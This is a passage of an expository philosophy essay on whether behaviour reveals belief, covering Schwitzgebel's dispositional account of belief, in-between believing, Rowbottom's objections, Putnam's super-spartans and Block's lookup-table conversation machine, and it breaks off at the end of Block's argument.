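# Whether behaviour can show what a system believes, and the doubts raised by Schwitzgebel and Porcher

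## What people do when they ascribe beliefs

To ascribe a belief is to say that someone or something believes a given proposition. People do this largely to make sense of one another, as when they say that a woman is hurrying because she thinks she is late. This works well when a person's words and acts agree. When they conflict, it is unclear which belief to ascribe, and philosophers disagree about why. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, holds that to believe something is to have a certain pattern of readiness to act, think and feel, so someone whose pattern is mixed may neither quite believe it nor quite fail to believe it. José Eduardo Porcher, a philosopher who accepts much of this account, argues that in such cases talk of belief does not help a science of the mind explain anything. Schwitzgebel, writing separately, does not draw this conclusion.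 Since people ascribe beliefs largely on the basis of behaviour, the same difficulty arises for animals and computer programs.

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than people do in conversation, where "I believe the shop is open" often hints at doubt and "her beliefs" suggests religion or politics. In philosophy, a belief is the attitude a person has whenever they take something to be the case, however dull or certain it is. According to Schwitzgebel's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Belief* (2006), which he has since revised, people believe that they have heads and that there is a coffee mug on the desk, and they still believe these things while thinking about something else.

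### Propositions and attitudes

When we say that a student, Mina, believes that class starts at 2 pm, the words after "that" pick out a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences, but they express the same proposition because they mean the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* defines propositions as the primary bearers of truth and falsity, and as things that different people can share as objects of their attitudes. This sharing helps explain some ordinary reasoning. If Charles believes everything Thomas said, and Thomas said that cats purr, then Charles believes that cats purr. The inference is easy to understand if there is a single thing that Thomas said and Charles believes. Philosophers still argue over whether propositions exist, but we can say what Charles believes without settling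 that question.

Belief is only one of the attitudes a person can take to a proposition. Mina believes that class starts at 2 pm, her roommate doubts it, and a classmate with a long bus ride fears it. Belief and desire differ in what has gone wrong when they don't match the world. If class starts at 3 pm, Mina has made a mistake, but if she had merely wanted it to start at 2 pm, she would only have failed to get what she wanted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* calls this a difference in direction of fit and uses it to sort the attitudes into belief-like and desire-like groups.

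The person who ascribes a belief supplies the sentence that picks out the proposition believed. The believer need not speak the language of that sentence, and on many views need not speak any language, which is why people ascribe beliefs to infants and dogs almost as readily as to each other.

### Explaining an act by a belief and a desire

At 1:50 pm Mina shuts her laptop, leaves the library and walks quickly across campus. A friend who sees her go explains that she believes class starts at 2 pm and wants to be there. The explanation depends on both the belief and the desire. Mina might have stayed if she had wanted to avoid the lecturer, and she would have kept reading if she had believed that class started at 3 pm. The friend also assumes, without saying so, that Mina has many other beliefs, such as that the classroom is on the far side of campus and that her watch is right. Anyone who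 knows what Mina believes and wants can also predict, before she leaves, roughly where she will be at 2 pm.

Philosophers use the term "folk psychology" for this everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by appeal to beliefs, desires and similar states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) lists other names for it, including "belief-desire psychology", and notes that many philosophers think moral, legal and clinical practices rest on it. On the traditional view, its main purpose is to predict and explain behaviour. Pluralists reply that people use folk psychology for many purposes and that it may have no main one. Even if they are right, the difficulty over mixed cases remains, because explaining and predicting are still among the things people try to do with it.

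In a 1963 article, the American philosopher Donald Davidson gave an influential account of what it takes for a belief and a desire to explain an act. Speaks (2004), in his notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, divides the account into two claims. The first is that a person's reason for doing something is a favourable attitude towards acts of a certain kind and a belief that this act is of that kind. Davidson called this pair a primary reason. For example, a man flips a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a burglar. He turns on the light intentionally but alerts the burglar unintentionally, and the difference seems to lie in what he wants and believes. He wants the light on and knows the switch will do it, but he has no wish to alert a burglar and no idea that he is doing so.

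Davidson's second claim is that the desire and the belief together cause the act. A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. Mina might want to attend class and believe that crossing the campus will get her there, but cross it because she has spotted an old friend by the gate. Her belief about the class makes the walk reasonable, but it is not why she walked. Davidson thought that only causation could distinguish the reason a person acts on from a reason she merely has. This put him at odds with the followers of Wittgenstein who then dominated the subject. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* recounts, they treated explanation by reasons as separate from explanation by causes.

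A belief and a desire explain an act only if they cause it in the right way. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement, but he did not choose it. Saying what the right way is has proved hard. Even so, Davidson's distinction gives a usable standard: to explain an act, an ascription must do more than make the act look sensible.

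Not everyone thinks folk psychology has to meet such a demanding standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates "heavy-duty" readings, on which ascriptions refer to inner items that cause behaviour, from "light-duty" readings, on which ascriptions can be useful whether or not such items exist. It lists Schwitzgebel's work under the light-duty heading. A light-duty reading assumes less about what is inside the head, but it also leaves fewer grounds for defending an ascription that stops being useful.

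### Behaviour and dispositions

Mina's walk across the campus is behaviour, because it happened and her friend saw it. A disposition is a readiness to act, feel or think in a certain way if certain conditions hold. Salt in a dry jar is disposed to dissolve in water, though none of it is dissolving. If a runner can do a six-minute mile, "she runs a six-minute mile" is true even while she is asleep. When we credit something with a disposition, we claim that something would happen in other conditions, and the claim is false if there are no conditions in which it would happen.

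People often have beliefs that do not show in their behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives three examples: someone recently paralysed, a resident of Moscow in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet about it, and an American homebody who believes there is at least one church in Nice but will never have occasion to act on that belief. Someone who watched the Muscovite for a month could not tell him from a neighbour who approves of the purges. The two men differ in what they would say if it were safe, and in what they think and feel in private.

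Behaviour is a sample of someone's dispositions, taken under whatever conditions happened to hold. A small or unrepresentative sample can mislead. When someone doesn't act as expected, their behaviour is especially hard to interpret, because they may lack the disposition, or may have it but be in circumstances that keep it from showing.

### Two jobs for one word

People use belief ascriptions in two ways, which Schwitzgebel (2017) distinguishes in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*. The first, which he calls the testimonial role, is to report or predict what a person would say. Someone who tells a third party that Mina believes class starts at 2 pm is doing something close to quoting her, whether or not she has spoken. The second, which he calls the predictive-explanatory role, is to predict and explain what a person will do, apart from what they say, given what they want.

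The class at 2 pm is his own example of the two jobs coinciding. Someone who believes that class starts at 2 pm would say so and, wanting to attend, would try to be there. Because what people say and what they do usually match in this way, we can infer either from the other, and as long as they match, one word is enough for both jobs. Asking Mina when her class starts is much easier than following her around, and her answer is normally a good guide to her movements.

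Schwitzgebel then describes Daniel, an invented graduate student in philosophy who says, passionately and without inner reservation, that low-wage workers deserve as much respect as the well paid. Daniel votes accordingly, tips generously and argues the point with his right-leaning uncle. But he spontaneously defers to doctors, lawyers and engineers, and not to people who serve food. His attempts to be nice to a restaurant worker come out forced and faintly condescending. In a shop, he hardly notices if a well-dressed man interrupts a badly dressed customer, but finds it rude if the badly dressed customer interrupts.

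Daniel is not lying, so nobody can dismiss his words as a false report of a settled opinion. He is not changing his mind from day to day either, because Schwitzgebel stipulates that his tendencies are stable and that he can display several at once, as when he speaks against class prejudice in a way that shows his own.

If someone asks Daniel whether he believes that the working poor deserve equal respect, he will say yes. Schwitzgebel thinks that any other reply, such as "kind of" or "it's complex", would probably mislead the questioner, who wanted Daniel's opinion rather than a list of his reflexes. His grandmother, who has watched him with waiters, asks whether he really believes it. Two custodians gossiping about him agree that he does not think people like them deserve much respect. At sixty, after years of badly paid work have ended his awe of the successful, Daniel himself may look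 back and say that at thirty he did not, deep down, believe it. All of these people are using ordinary English correctly, but some are concerned with Daniel's stated opinion and others with how he reacts to and treats people, and no single answer about what he believes serves both purposes.

Schwitzgebel concludes that ordinary talk rests on the simplifying assumption that both jobs track one thing, what the person believes. Where the assumption fails, some part of the practice has to change. Daniel's case is invented, so it cannot show how often the assumption fails, though he is ordinary enough that most readers will know somebody like him. The case does show that the everyday use of "believes" leaves some questions open.

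### Three accounts of believing

What we say about Daniel depends partly on what we think believing is. According to representationalism, to believe something is to have an inner representation with that content that plays the right causal role. On this view, Mina has stored a representation that class starts at 2 pm, and she retrieves it when she looks at the clock and works out what to do. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) defend a version in which these representations have internal structure, and generalisations about how people acquire, store and change beliefs determine what counts as a belief.

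Dispositionalism is the view that believing something is just having a suitable pattern of dispositions. On this view, Mina's belief that class starts at 2 pm consists in her readiness to say so, to set off in time and to feel surprised if she finds the room empty, whatever machinery produces that readiness. Schwitzgebel (2022) defends this account in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, though he concedes that representationalism is probably the dominant one.

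Interpretationism is the view that the best overall interpretation of what someone says and does determines what they believe. Davidson and Daniel Dennett both held versions of it. For Dennett, a thing has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires reveals patterns in its behaviour that would otherwise be hard to see. He wrote in *Intentional Systems* (Dennett 1971) that whether something is an intentional system depends on the strategies of whoever is trying to explain and predict its behaviour.

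All three accounts agree about Mina. She has the representation, she has the dispositions, and any sensible interpreter would credit her with the belief.

### The question in mixed cases

Suppose a stranger is told only that Daniel believes the working poor deserve equal respect. The stranger will correctly expect him to tip well and to quarrel with his uncle, but will wrongly expect him to listen to a cleaner as attentively as to a surgeon. If told instead that Daniel does *not* believe it, the stranger will be right about the cleaner but wrong about the tipping and the quarrel. Someone who knew in detail how Daniel behaves in different situations could predict him well, but would be relying on that detail and might no longer need the belief ascription.

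When behaviour is inconsistent, does saying that a person or a system believes something still explain or predict anything that a description of its particular dispositions would not? The answer may differ for prediction and explanation. "Daniel believes in equal respect" is a fair guide to his vote, so it predicts something. By Davidson's standard, it explains the vote only if he voted as he did because of that belief, and it plainly does not explain why he defers to a stranger in a good suit.

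In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel advises neither ascribing the belief nor denying it in such cases, and instead describing the person's dispositions in more detail. He thinks this suits people's aims in ascribing beliefs. Porcher's doubt is that if the more detailed description explains everything, a science of the mind may not need the belief.

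## Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Schwitzgebel's advice to describe Daniel's dispositions in detail rests on a view of belief that goes back to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle holds that a skater's belief that the ice is dangerously thin consists in being prone to act, think and feel in certain ways. The skater readily tells himself and others that the ice is thin, agrees when they say so, objects when they deny it and draws conclusions from it. He is also likely to skate carefully, shudder, imagine accidents and warn other skaters.

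Ryle called such dispositions "multi-track", as Schwitzgebel notes in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. Salt's solubility shows only when the salt dissolves, but the skater's belief shows in his speech, movement, imagination and feeling. Because believing something involves so many tendencies, a person can have some of them without the others. The skater might shudder on the ice while insisting that it is sound.

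Nobody else can observe Ryle's skater imagining disasters, and elsewhere in the book Ryle allows for silent conversations with oneself and tunes that run through one's head. For this reason, Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, counts Ryle, "perhaps a bit optimistically", as the first defender of his own view, though a wavering one. Philosophers usually remember Ryle as a behaviourist who wanted to replace talk about the mind with talk about observable conduct.

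### The dispositional stereotype

Schwitzgebel starts with a general form for dispositions, in which object O will enter state S, or is likely to, if condition C holds. C's coming to hold is the trigger, and O's entering S is the manifestation. For salt, the trigger is being put in water and the manifestation is dissolving. Carlos is disposed to get angry about his car today if its failing to start would probably make him angry.

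A stereotype, in Schwitzgebel's sense, is a cluster of properties that people tend to associate with something. Stripes and four legs belong to the stereotype of a tiger. A white or three-legged tiger is still a tiger, though not a stereotypical one. In a dispositional stereotype, all the properties are dispositions. The stereotype for being hot-tempered includes responding angrily to minor provocations and cooling off slowly after a fight, and being hot-tempered is nothing more than matching it. Schwitzgebel holds that believing a proposition is likewise nothing more than matching the dispositional stereotype for believing it, to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects.

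Nobody needs to have worked out the stereotype in advance. Perhaps no one has ever wondered whether Ed's bowling ball is full of custard, but most of us could say roughly how a person who believed it would behave at the bowling alley. People may disagree about the less central dispositions, as they do about what is typical of a chair, so long as they agree about most of the central ones. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), a short restatement of the view, Schwitzgebel allows that scientists might construct the stereotype instead of taking it from folk psychology.

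A belief stereotype includes three kinds of dispositions. Behavioural dispositions are tendencies to say and do things. Phenomenal dispositions are tendencies to have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise. Cognitive dispositions are tendencies to enter mental states that cannot be fully described in terms of conscious experience, as when someone draws a conclusion or acquires a new desire. Some dispositions combine these kinds.

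Because the account includes phenomenal dispositions, it avoids objections that had badly damaged behaviourism. Hilary Putnam imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain but show almost none of the usual signs of it. Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", who have beliefs and desires about the weather but are incapable of acting on them. If belief were only a matter of behaviour, the weather watchers would have no beliefs. On Schwitzgebel's account they do, because they have the experiences and draw the inferences that go with such beliefs, and their inability to act excuses the missing behaviour.

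What a person does because of a belief depends on what else she believes and wants, as Mina's walk to class illustrates. Roderick Chisholm objected that any list of the dispositions that make up a belief must therefore mention other mental states. This would make the account circular if it were meant to translate all talk about the mind into talk about behaviour. Schwitzgebel instead wants to know when it is right to say that someone believes a particular thing, and he takes her other beliefs and desires for granted while answering.

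### Beer in the fridge

Schwitzgebel's main example is Joe, a man who believes there is beer in his fridge. The table lists some of the dispositions that go with this belief.

| Kind | If this happens | Joe is likely to |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Someone asks what he has to drink | Say that there is beer in the fridge |
| Behavioural | He wants a beer | Look in the fridge |
| Behavioural | A thirsty guest arrives | Offer the guest a beer |
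| Phenomenal | He thinks about drinks for the evening | Say silently to himself, "There's beer in my fridge" |
| Phenomenal | He opens the fridge and finds no beer | Feel surprised |
| Cognitive | He wonders whether there is any beer in the house | Conclude that there is |
| Mixed | The beer seems to have run out unexpectedly | Search the fridge anxiously |

It is always right to say that Joe believes there is beer in the fridge if he has every disposition in the stereotype, and never right if he has none of them. In between, the ascription is more appropriate the more of these dispositions he has and the more central they are.

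Suppose that Joe is only fairly sure about the beer. When the guest arrives he says, "Let me check", and he would be mildly surprised to find none. His dispositions have all weakened together, compared with the standard case. We might still say that he believes there is beer, or just that he suspects it, depending on how much it matters to get this right.

Now suppose the fridge is full of Budweiser, and Joe knows this but doesn't think Budweiser is a type of beer. He completely lacks some of the dispositions that go with believing there is beer in the fridge, but fully has others. He will tell a guest who asks for beer that he has none, and he won't look in the fridge when he wants a beer himself. Yet if he opened the door and found the bottles gone, he would be as surprised as anyone. Saying that he believes there is beer in the fridge would lead the guest to expect an offer that won't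 come, while saying that he doesn't would suggest that he expects an empty shelf. We would do better to explain what he thinks about Budweiser.

No single disposition in the table is necessary or sufficient for the belief. Even the most plausible candidate for a sufficient one, the tendency to feel inward assent to the sentence "There is beer in my fridge", is not enough. People sometimes feel assent to sentences they don't really understand, and self-deceived people feel assent to things that much of their conduct contradicts.

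Darrell Rowbottom asks how anyone could measure the proportion of dispositions a person has. He points out in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief* (2007) that a proportion seems to require a finite number of dispositions, and it is far from clear that the number is finite. Schwitzgebel agrees that the list could go on indefinitely, so his "proportion" cannot be a literal count. It is a rough guide, like the one we use to judge one chair more typical than another, and it does not settle cases where the match is good in some respects and bad in others.

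Whether a match is close enough also depends on why someone is asking. Schwitzgebel describes a child who has learned for a test that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but who isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. If we want to know how she will do in a quiz on dates, we can say that she believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620. If we want to know whether she would conclude that Europeans landed there in that year, we shouldn't say so. Her state of mind is the same in both cases, but different dispositions matter for each question.

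### Other things being equal

If Joe is stingy, he may not offer his guest a beer or even admit to having any, but this is no reason to doubt that he believes the beer is there. The dispositions in the table hold only if other things are equal, or *ceteris paribus*. Joe is disposed to agree that there is beer in his fridge if he hears the question, understands the language, can reply and has not decided to lie. It may be impossible to list every such condition, but the same is true of many useful generalisations. For example, traffic on the Los Angeles freeways slows down at about five o'clock on weekdays, unless it is a public holiday or a freak snowstorm has closed the roads. The generalisation is still useful despite these exceptions.

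When Joe fails to act as a believer would, we therefore need to know why. Suppose his guest asks for a beer, and Joe says nothing because a bomb will go off if he speaks. This is an excused non-manifestation. Joe is disposed to say that there is beer, but the bomb keeps him from doing so, and his silence doesn't count at all against saying that he believes there is beer.

Suppose instead that there is no bomb, and Joe tells his guest there is no beer in the fridge. He isn't lying, he has understood the question, and nothing outside him explains his answer. We would then naturally conclude that he lacks the disposition and doesn't realise the beer is there.

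The two failures differ in what they lead us to expect. If somebody defused the bomb, Joe would behave like any other believer, and even while it is armed he may be thinking about the beer. But his sincere denial makes it likely that he will depart from the stereotype in other ways too, such as by going out to buy beer. Schwitzgebel considers a rule that would excuse a failure if it stays confined to a narrow range of circumstances. He concludes that the rule would add little, because we excuse an exception to a generalisation exactly when we think the generalisation still holds well enough. To apply the rule, we would have to judge how far the breakdown is likely to spread and how much it matters in the circumstances where we expect it. He thinks practised judgement does this better than any explicit principle, in both science and everyday life, and he accepts that some cases will be neither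 clearly excused nor clearly unexcused.

Excuses must have limits, since otherwise we could defend any ascription by excusing everything that counted against it. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel suggests, as a rough test, that we should reject an excuse if accepting it would make the generalisation less useful. The test might apply to Daniel, who habitually defers to the well dressed wherever he goes. Suppose we said that he fully believes in equal respect and that this habit merely keeps the belief from showing. We could then learn nothing about how he treats the people he meets from the claim that he believes in equal respect.

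### Between believing and not believing

Given these limits, some people will have only part of the pattern and no excuse for lacking the rest. Schwitzgebel's *In-Between Believing* (2001) introduces the term "in-between state of belief" for their condition. A person is in such a state if it is not quite accurate to describe her either as believing a proposition or as failing to believe it. He argues that such states are common and illustrates them with three cases.

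In his first year at university, Schwitzgebel lived across the hall from a student named Konstantin and fully believed that Konstantin had the surname he did. At eighty he will have no memory of Konstantin. In between, he will remember the surname in some situations and not in others. He must lose the belief eventually, but it seems odd to suppose that he loses it at a particular moment. His 2002 paper describes similar stages in forgetting an old telephone number. At first he could recite it easily. Later he needed some effort, and then a prompt. Eventually he may only be able to pick it out from a list. At the prompted stage, he is quite confident of the number when something reminds him of it, and otherwise has no idea what it is.

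In the second case, Roshini teaches ten-year-olds about prime numbers. When she lists the low primes, she correctly leaves out 1. But she sometimes gives the class a definition that fails to exclude it, such as "a number that only 1 and itself divide". Most of the time she would happily agree that her definition is right, but she would correct it if someone pressed her about 1.

Antonio feels sure that God plays a part in events when he is in church, when a child is born or when a friend dies. At other times he feels just as sure that there is no God. In *Belief* (1969), the Oxford philosopher H. H. Price described a similar man, whose religion governs his thoughts and feelings on Sundays but hardly affects him for the rest of the week. Price called this condition half-belief, and Rowbottom cites his book as a precedent for Schwitzgebel's idea.

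Rowbottom doubts that any of the three cases shows in-between belief. He argues that the case of Konstantin's surname may concern memory rather than belief. He adds that even when the two students were neighbours, Schwitzgebel would have failed to recall the name if he had been blind drunk. If failing to remember in some circumstances makes a belief in-between, then every belief is in-between. The distinction between excused and absent dispositions helps answer this objection, because drunkenness blocks recall only temporarily, which excuses the failure, whereas decades of forgetting remove the ability itself.

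His objection to Roshini's case is harder to answer. He thinks she has inconsistent beliefs, as even brilliant people sometimes do. We could say that she believes both her definition and that 1 is not prime, which would explain most of what she does in the classroom. It wouldn't explain how easily she would give up the definition if someone asked about 1, but a person who believed the definition might give it up just as easily.

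Rowbottom objects to the Antonio example because he thinks strength of feeling is a poor guide to belief. He quotes the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1926 that "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". The objection is less serious because Schwitzgebel treats feelings as only one part of a larger pattern. A full description of Antonio would also cover what he says in argument and how he acts.

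### Degrees of confidence

Many philosophers think of belief as a matter of degree, and represent a person's confidence in a proposition by a number from 0, for certainty that it is false, to 1, for certainty that it is true. A middling degree of confidence, such as 0.7, describes some people who are in between believing and not believing, like the Joe who wants to check the fridge before promising anyone a beer. Schwitzgebel accepts that low confidence is one way of falling short of the stereotype.

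He denies that it captures the rest, and one of his examples shows why. Geraldine's teenage son, Adam, smokes marijuana. Over lunch, she criticizes a friend's parenting because his daughter uses drugs, and says with complete sincerity that Adam has no such problem. But when Adam comes home late at night with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid and suspicious, and sees through his denials. She would tell her therapist in one mood that he smokes, and sincerely take it back in another.

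At lunch and at two in the morning, Geraldine is confident of opposite things about whether her son smokes marijuana. A mother who was 0.7 confident that he did would be unsure both times. Averaging Geraldine's confidence across situations might well give 0.7, but that figure would describe a hesitation she seldom shows. A single number also doesn't show how a person departs from the stereotype. Two people may fall equally short of believing something, one in what he says and the other in how he feels, and we would need to know which is which to predict either of them.

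Rowbottom replies that confidence depends on background information, which can differ from one situation to the next. If D(p, B) is a person's degree of belief in a proposition p given background information B, then D(p, B) = 0 is consistent with D(p, B₁) = 1, where B₁ is different information. On this view, Geraldine's confidence at lunch can differ from her confidence in the middle of the night because she has different information before her. If only her mood has changed, her degree of belief may be unstable, and she may be irrational to let it vary, but it is still a degree of belief. Rowbottom suggests that in-between believing may be a degree of belief at a given time that is highly sensitive to changes in context.

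His reply shows that defenders of degrees of belief can describe such people, but not with a single number. To describe Geraldine, they need one number for lunch, another for the small hours and others for her moods at the therapist's, and an account of what moves her from one to the next. This is already close to a description of her dispositions, though it covers only her confidence and leaves out her fear and suspicion, unless these can be traced to her confidence.

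Schwitzgebel later objects that someone mowing the lawn, with her mind on nothing in particular, still has a general attitude, which an account of shifting confidence doesn't specify. He adds that a person can sincerely judge one thing and react in the opposite way at the same moment. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, answers that a degree of belief may stay constant while she mows or washes up, and change only when something specific triggers it. An apparent conflict at a single moment might be a rapid fluctuation, or the person might be mistaken about her own confidence. He also points out that degrees of belief can themselves be dispositions. Ramsey described a degree of belief as roughly how far a person is prepared to act on it. Rowbottom claims only that shifting is a real possibility in such cases, and he admits that it would be very hard to distinguish from an unusual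 but steady pattern of dispositions.

### No further fact

Geraldine is now at work, concentrating on a client's account and not thinking about Adam at all. Schwitzgebel thinks that we could know everything about her and still be unable to say whether she believes that he smokes marijuana. Once we have described what she is disposed to do, feel and think, there are "no further facts to report." In his view, her mind contains no internal chalkboard on which we could find the belief written. Representationalists disagree, and Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that inner representations explain such cases better.

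Rowbottom offers a counterexample based on Ryle's skater. A man skates warily, shudders and privately tells himself that the ice is thin, but he warns nobody and doesn't object when others call it safe. His dispositions look mixed. He is probably a nasty prankster who is sure the ice is thin and would love to see someone fall through it. So there seems to be a fact about what he believes beyond his mixed pattern of dispositions.

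Schwitzgebel answers that the prankster has an excuse. The prankster would warn the others if he didn't want them to fall in, so his silence does not count against the belief, and he still matches the stereotype. The answer is convincing, but it makes the claim about further facts depend on the distinction between excused and absent dispositions. To settle what the prankster believes, we need to know why he keeps quiet as well as what he does and fails to do on the ice. Schwitzgebel admits that sorting good excuses from bad ones is partly a matter of judgement.

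The account must also explain how a belief could cause anything, since on Davidson's view a belief explains an act only if it helps to cause it. A pattern of dispositions may seem a summary of what a person would do rather than a cause of it. Schwitzgebel replies in a note that something in the believer presumably underlies the dispositions and causes their manifestations, as the structure of salt underlies its dissolving. He would call that underlying state the belief, provided it always goes together with the right pattern. Joe's belief could then cause his trip to the fridge. It is less clear how this reply applies to Geraldine, because her pattern is incomplete and there may be no single state underlying the parts she has.

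In 2002 Schwitzgebel offered his dispositional account as a useful way of thinking about belief, not as a discovery of what belief really is. He meant it to supplement representational accounts. He has since become less conciliatory. *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2026) argues that we should be dispositionalists *rather than* representationalists, because representationalism assumes too much about how the mind works inside.

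Even if a belief is only a pattern of dispositions, Schwitzgebel thinks the word "believes" is useful because it lets us infer other dispositions from a few. People who have some of the dispositions in a stereotype usually have many of the others. A guest who hears Joe say that there is beer in the fridge can expect him to look there when he wants one and to be surprised if it is gone, without ever having seen him do either. Schwitzgebel concedes that the stereotypes would have little use if most people were like Geraldine. A friend who knows only what she said at lunch has no good reason to expect her to be calm when Adam comes home. For Geraldine, as for Daniel, Schwitzgebel would instead describe the particular dispositions or point to a familiar way of departing from the stereotype, such as self-deception.

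## What behaviour alone cannot settle

Geraldine's lunch companion would learn more about what she believes by staying until Adam came home. But watching longer cannot settle every question about belief, because different beliefs can produce the same behaviour.

### One umbrella, two beliefs

Nadia and Tom each leave home with an umbrella. Suppose that for each of them, carrying it is as bad as losing 2 units of whatever they care about. Nadia thinks the chance of rain is 0.8, and getting wet would be a loss of 5 for her. Her expected loss without the umbrella is 0.8 × 5 = 4, which is more than 2, so she takes it. Tom thinks the chance of rain is only 0.1, but he is wearing a borrowed suede jacket, and getting wet would be a loss of 50 for him. His expected loss without the umbrella is 0.1 × 50 = 5, so he takes his too.

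A neighbour who sees them from her window might say that both believe it will rain, but she would be right only about Nadia. Let *p* be the probability someone gives to rain, *w* how bad it would be for them to get wet, and *c* how bad it would be to carry an umbrella. A person who chooses the option with the better expected outcome takes the umbrella whenever *pw* > *c*. Here *c* is 2, so the neighbour can infer only that *pw* is greater than 2, which fits either a high *p* with a low *w* or a low *p* with a high *w*.

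If beliefs and desires produce behaviour together, different combinations of them can produce the same disposition. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), traces this point to an objection that Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach made to behaviourism. Even our descriptions of behaviour often assume a mental cause. Block notes elsewhere that the same movements might be a throw or a dance to shake off ants.

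To tell Nadia and Tom apart, the neighbour needs a choice that depends on the chance of rain but not on the jacket. She could offer each of them a small bet that wins 1 if it rains and loses 1 if it stays dry. Nadia expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so she accepts. Tom expects to lose 0.8, so he declines. The neighbour could also wait for a day when Tom thinks rain just as unlikely but is wearing an old coat. If he would lose only 5 by getting wet, his expected loss without the umbrella falls to 0.5, and he leaves it at home.

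Both tests assume something about what people want. The bet assumes that money is worth the same in wet weather as in dry. Leila, who would need a taxi if it rained, might value money three times as much on a wet day. She would accept the bet even if she thought the chance of rain was only 0.4, because 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, which is what Nadia expects to gain. Ramsey showed in 1926 how a series of choices among suitable gambles could reveal both a person's degrees of belief and the strength of her desires, provided her choices are consistent with one another.

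The same ambiguity arises when someone goes along with a group's wrong answer, since she may believe the answer or merely dislike standing out.

### Masks and pretenders

Behaviour is a finite sample of someone's dispositions, so even a long record of it can mislead if it all comes from the same conditions. Salt sealed in wax is still soluble, but it won't dissolve however often we put it in water. Philosophers say that the wax masks the salt's solubility. In people, masking produces the excused non-manifestations that Schwitzgebel describes. For example, we might learn less about what the silent Muscovite believed from watching him for ten years during the terror than from one evening when he felt safe.

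Pretence is harder to deal with, because a pretender may notice that we are testing him and change what he does. The standard example is the super-spartans, whom Putnam (1965) invented in *Brains and Behavior* to attack the behaviourist idea that talk about the mind can be translated into talk about behaviour. They dislike pain as much as anyone, but for ideological reasons they have trained themselves not to wince, scream or sweat. If asked, they may admit in a pleasant, well-modulated voice that they are in agony.

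A behaviourist might reply that their children still cry, which entitles us to say that the species feels pain. So Putnam supposes that after millions of years the children are born sharing the adults' ideals. Then one adult abandons those ideals and begins to wince and groan, reporting that his pains are no worse than before. The behaviourist would have to say, absurdly in Putnam's view, that we can properly ascribe pain to all the others only because this one man lived.

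Putnam then imagines super-super-spartans, who never admit to pain and pretend not to know the word. Each of them may think that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family. Putnam's subject is pain, but the example also applies to belief, because each of these people knows he is in pain and so has a belief that he never shows.

Putnam compares pain to polio. After the discovery of the polio virus, doctors said that some patients with every symptom but no virus had not had polio. By "polio" they meant whatever normally causes the symptoms. Putnam thinks that pain is likewise the usual cause of groaning and wincing, and that a cause can be present without its usual effects.

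A behaviourist may object that if super-super-spartans never show their pain, nobody could test whether they have any. Putnam answers that we could look at their brains. Suppose scientists found waves coming from human brains that a simple scheme decoded into people's unspoken thoughts, and the same scheme decoded the waves from super-super-spartan brains into coherent complaints about pain. That would be strong evidence of pain, though not proof. Putnam adds that scientists might later detect a second kind of wave, which decoded into gloating about how well the first kind had fooled the Earthlings. The brain evidence would be open to revision, but it wouldn't depend on what the super-super-spartans chose to reveal.

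*Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms*, a defence of behaviourism, replies that few behaviourists claimed that everyone in pain behaves in the same obvious way. Most claimed only that being in one mental state rather than another makes some discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave. This claim is more plausible, and Putnam's convert seems to fit it, since the others would presumably groan too if they gave up their ideals. But nobody could discover the difference by watching them while they still hold those ideals. We have also described the difference by mentioning their ideals, which are a matter of what they believe and want.

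Schwitzgebel can accept that description, and he says contrary interests excuse the super-spartans' missing behaviour. This protects his account of what belief *is*. It helps an observer less, because she can't tell that they have an excuse unless she knows about their ideals or what they feel.

### Block's machine

Super-spartans hide a mental state they have. Block asks whether something could also perfectly fake one it lacks. Someone who is not in pain can pretend to be, but it is hard to see how an unintelligent system could keep up a perfect pretence of intelligence, since pretending that well would seem to require intelligence.

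Block argues against a definition of conversational intelligence that he adapts from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He leaves out the judge because judges can be gullible or prejudiced. Under his definition, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He includes the word "capacity" so that the definition covers a paralysed person, and a clever person who prefers to seem stupid.

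1. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, because there is a limit to how much they can type and English has finitely many words.
2. A very large and clever team could in principle list every such conversation in which one party's remarks all make sense. To keep the replies in character, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A simple machine could store the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. When the person answers, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth, and so on.
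4. This machine can reply sensibly for an hour to anything anyone types, so it is intelligent according to the definition.
5. But it only looks up sentences that other people thought of. Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
6. The definition is therefore wrong, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

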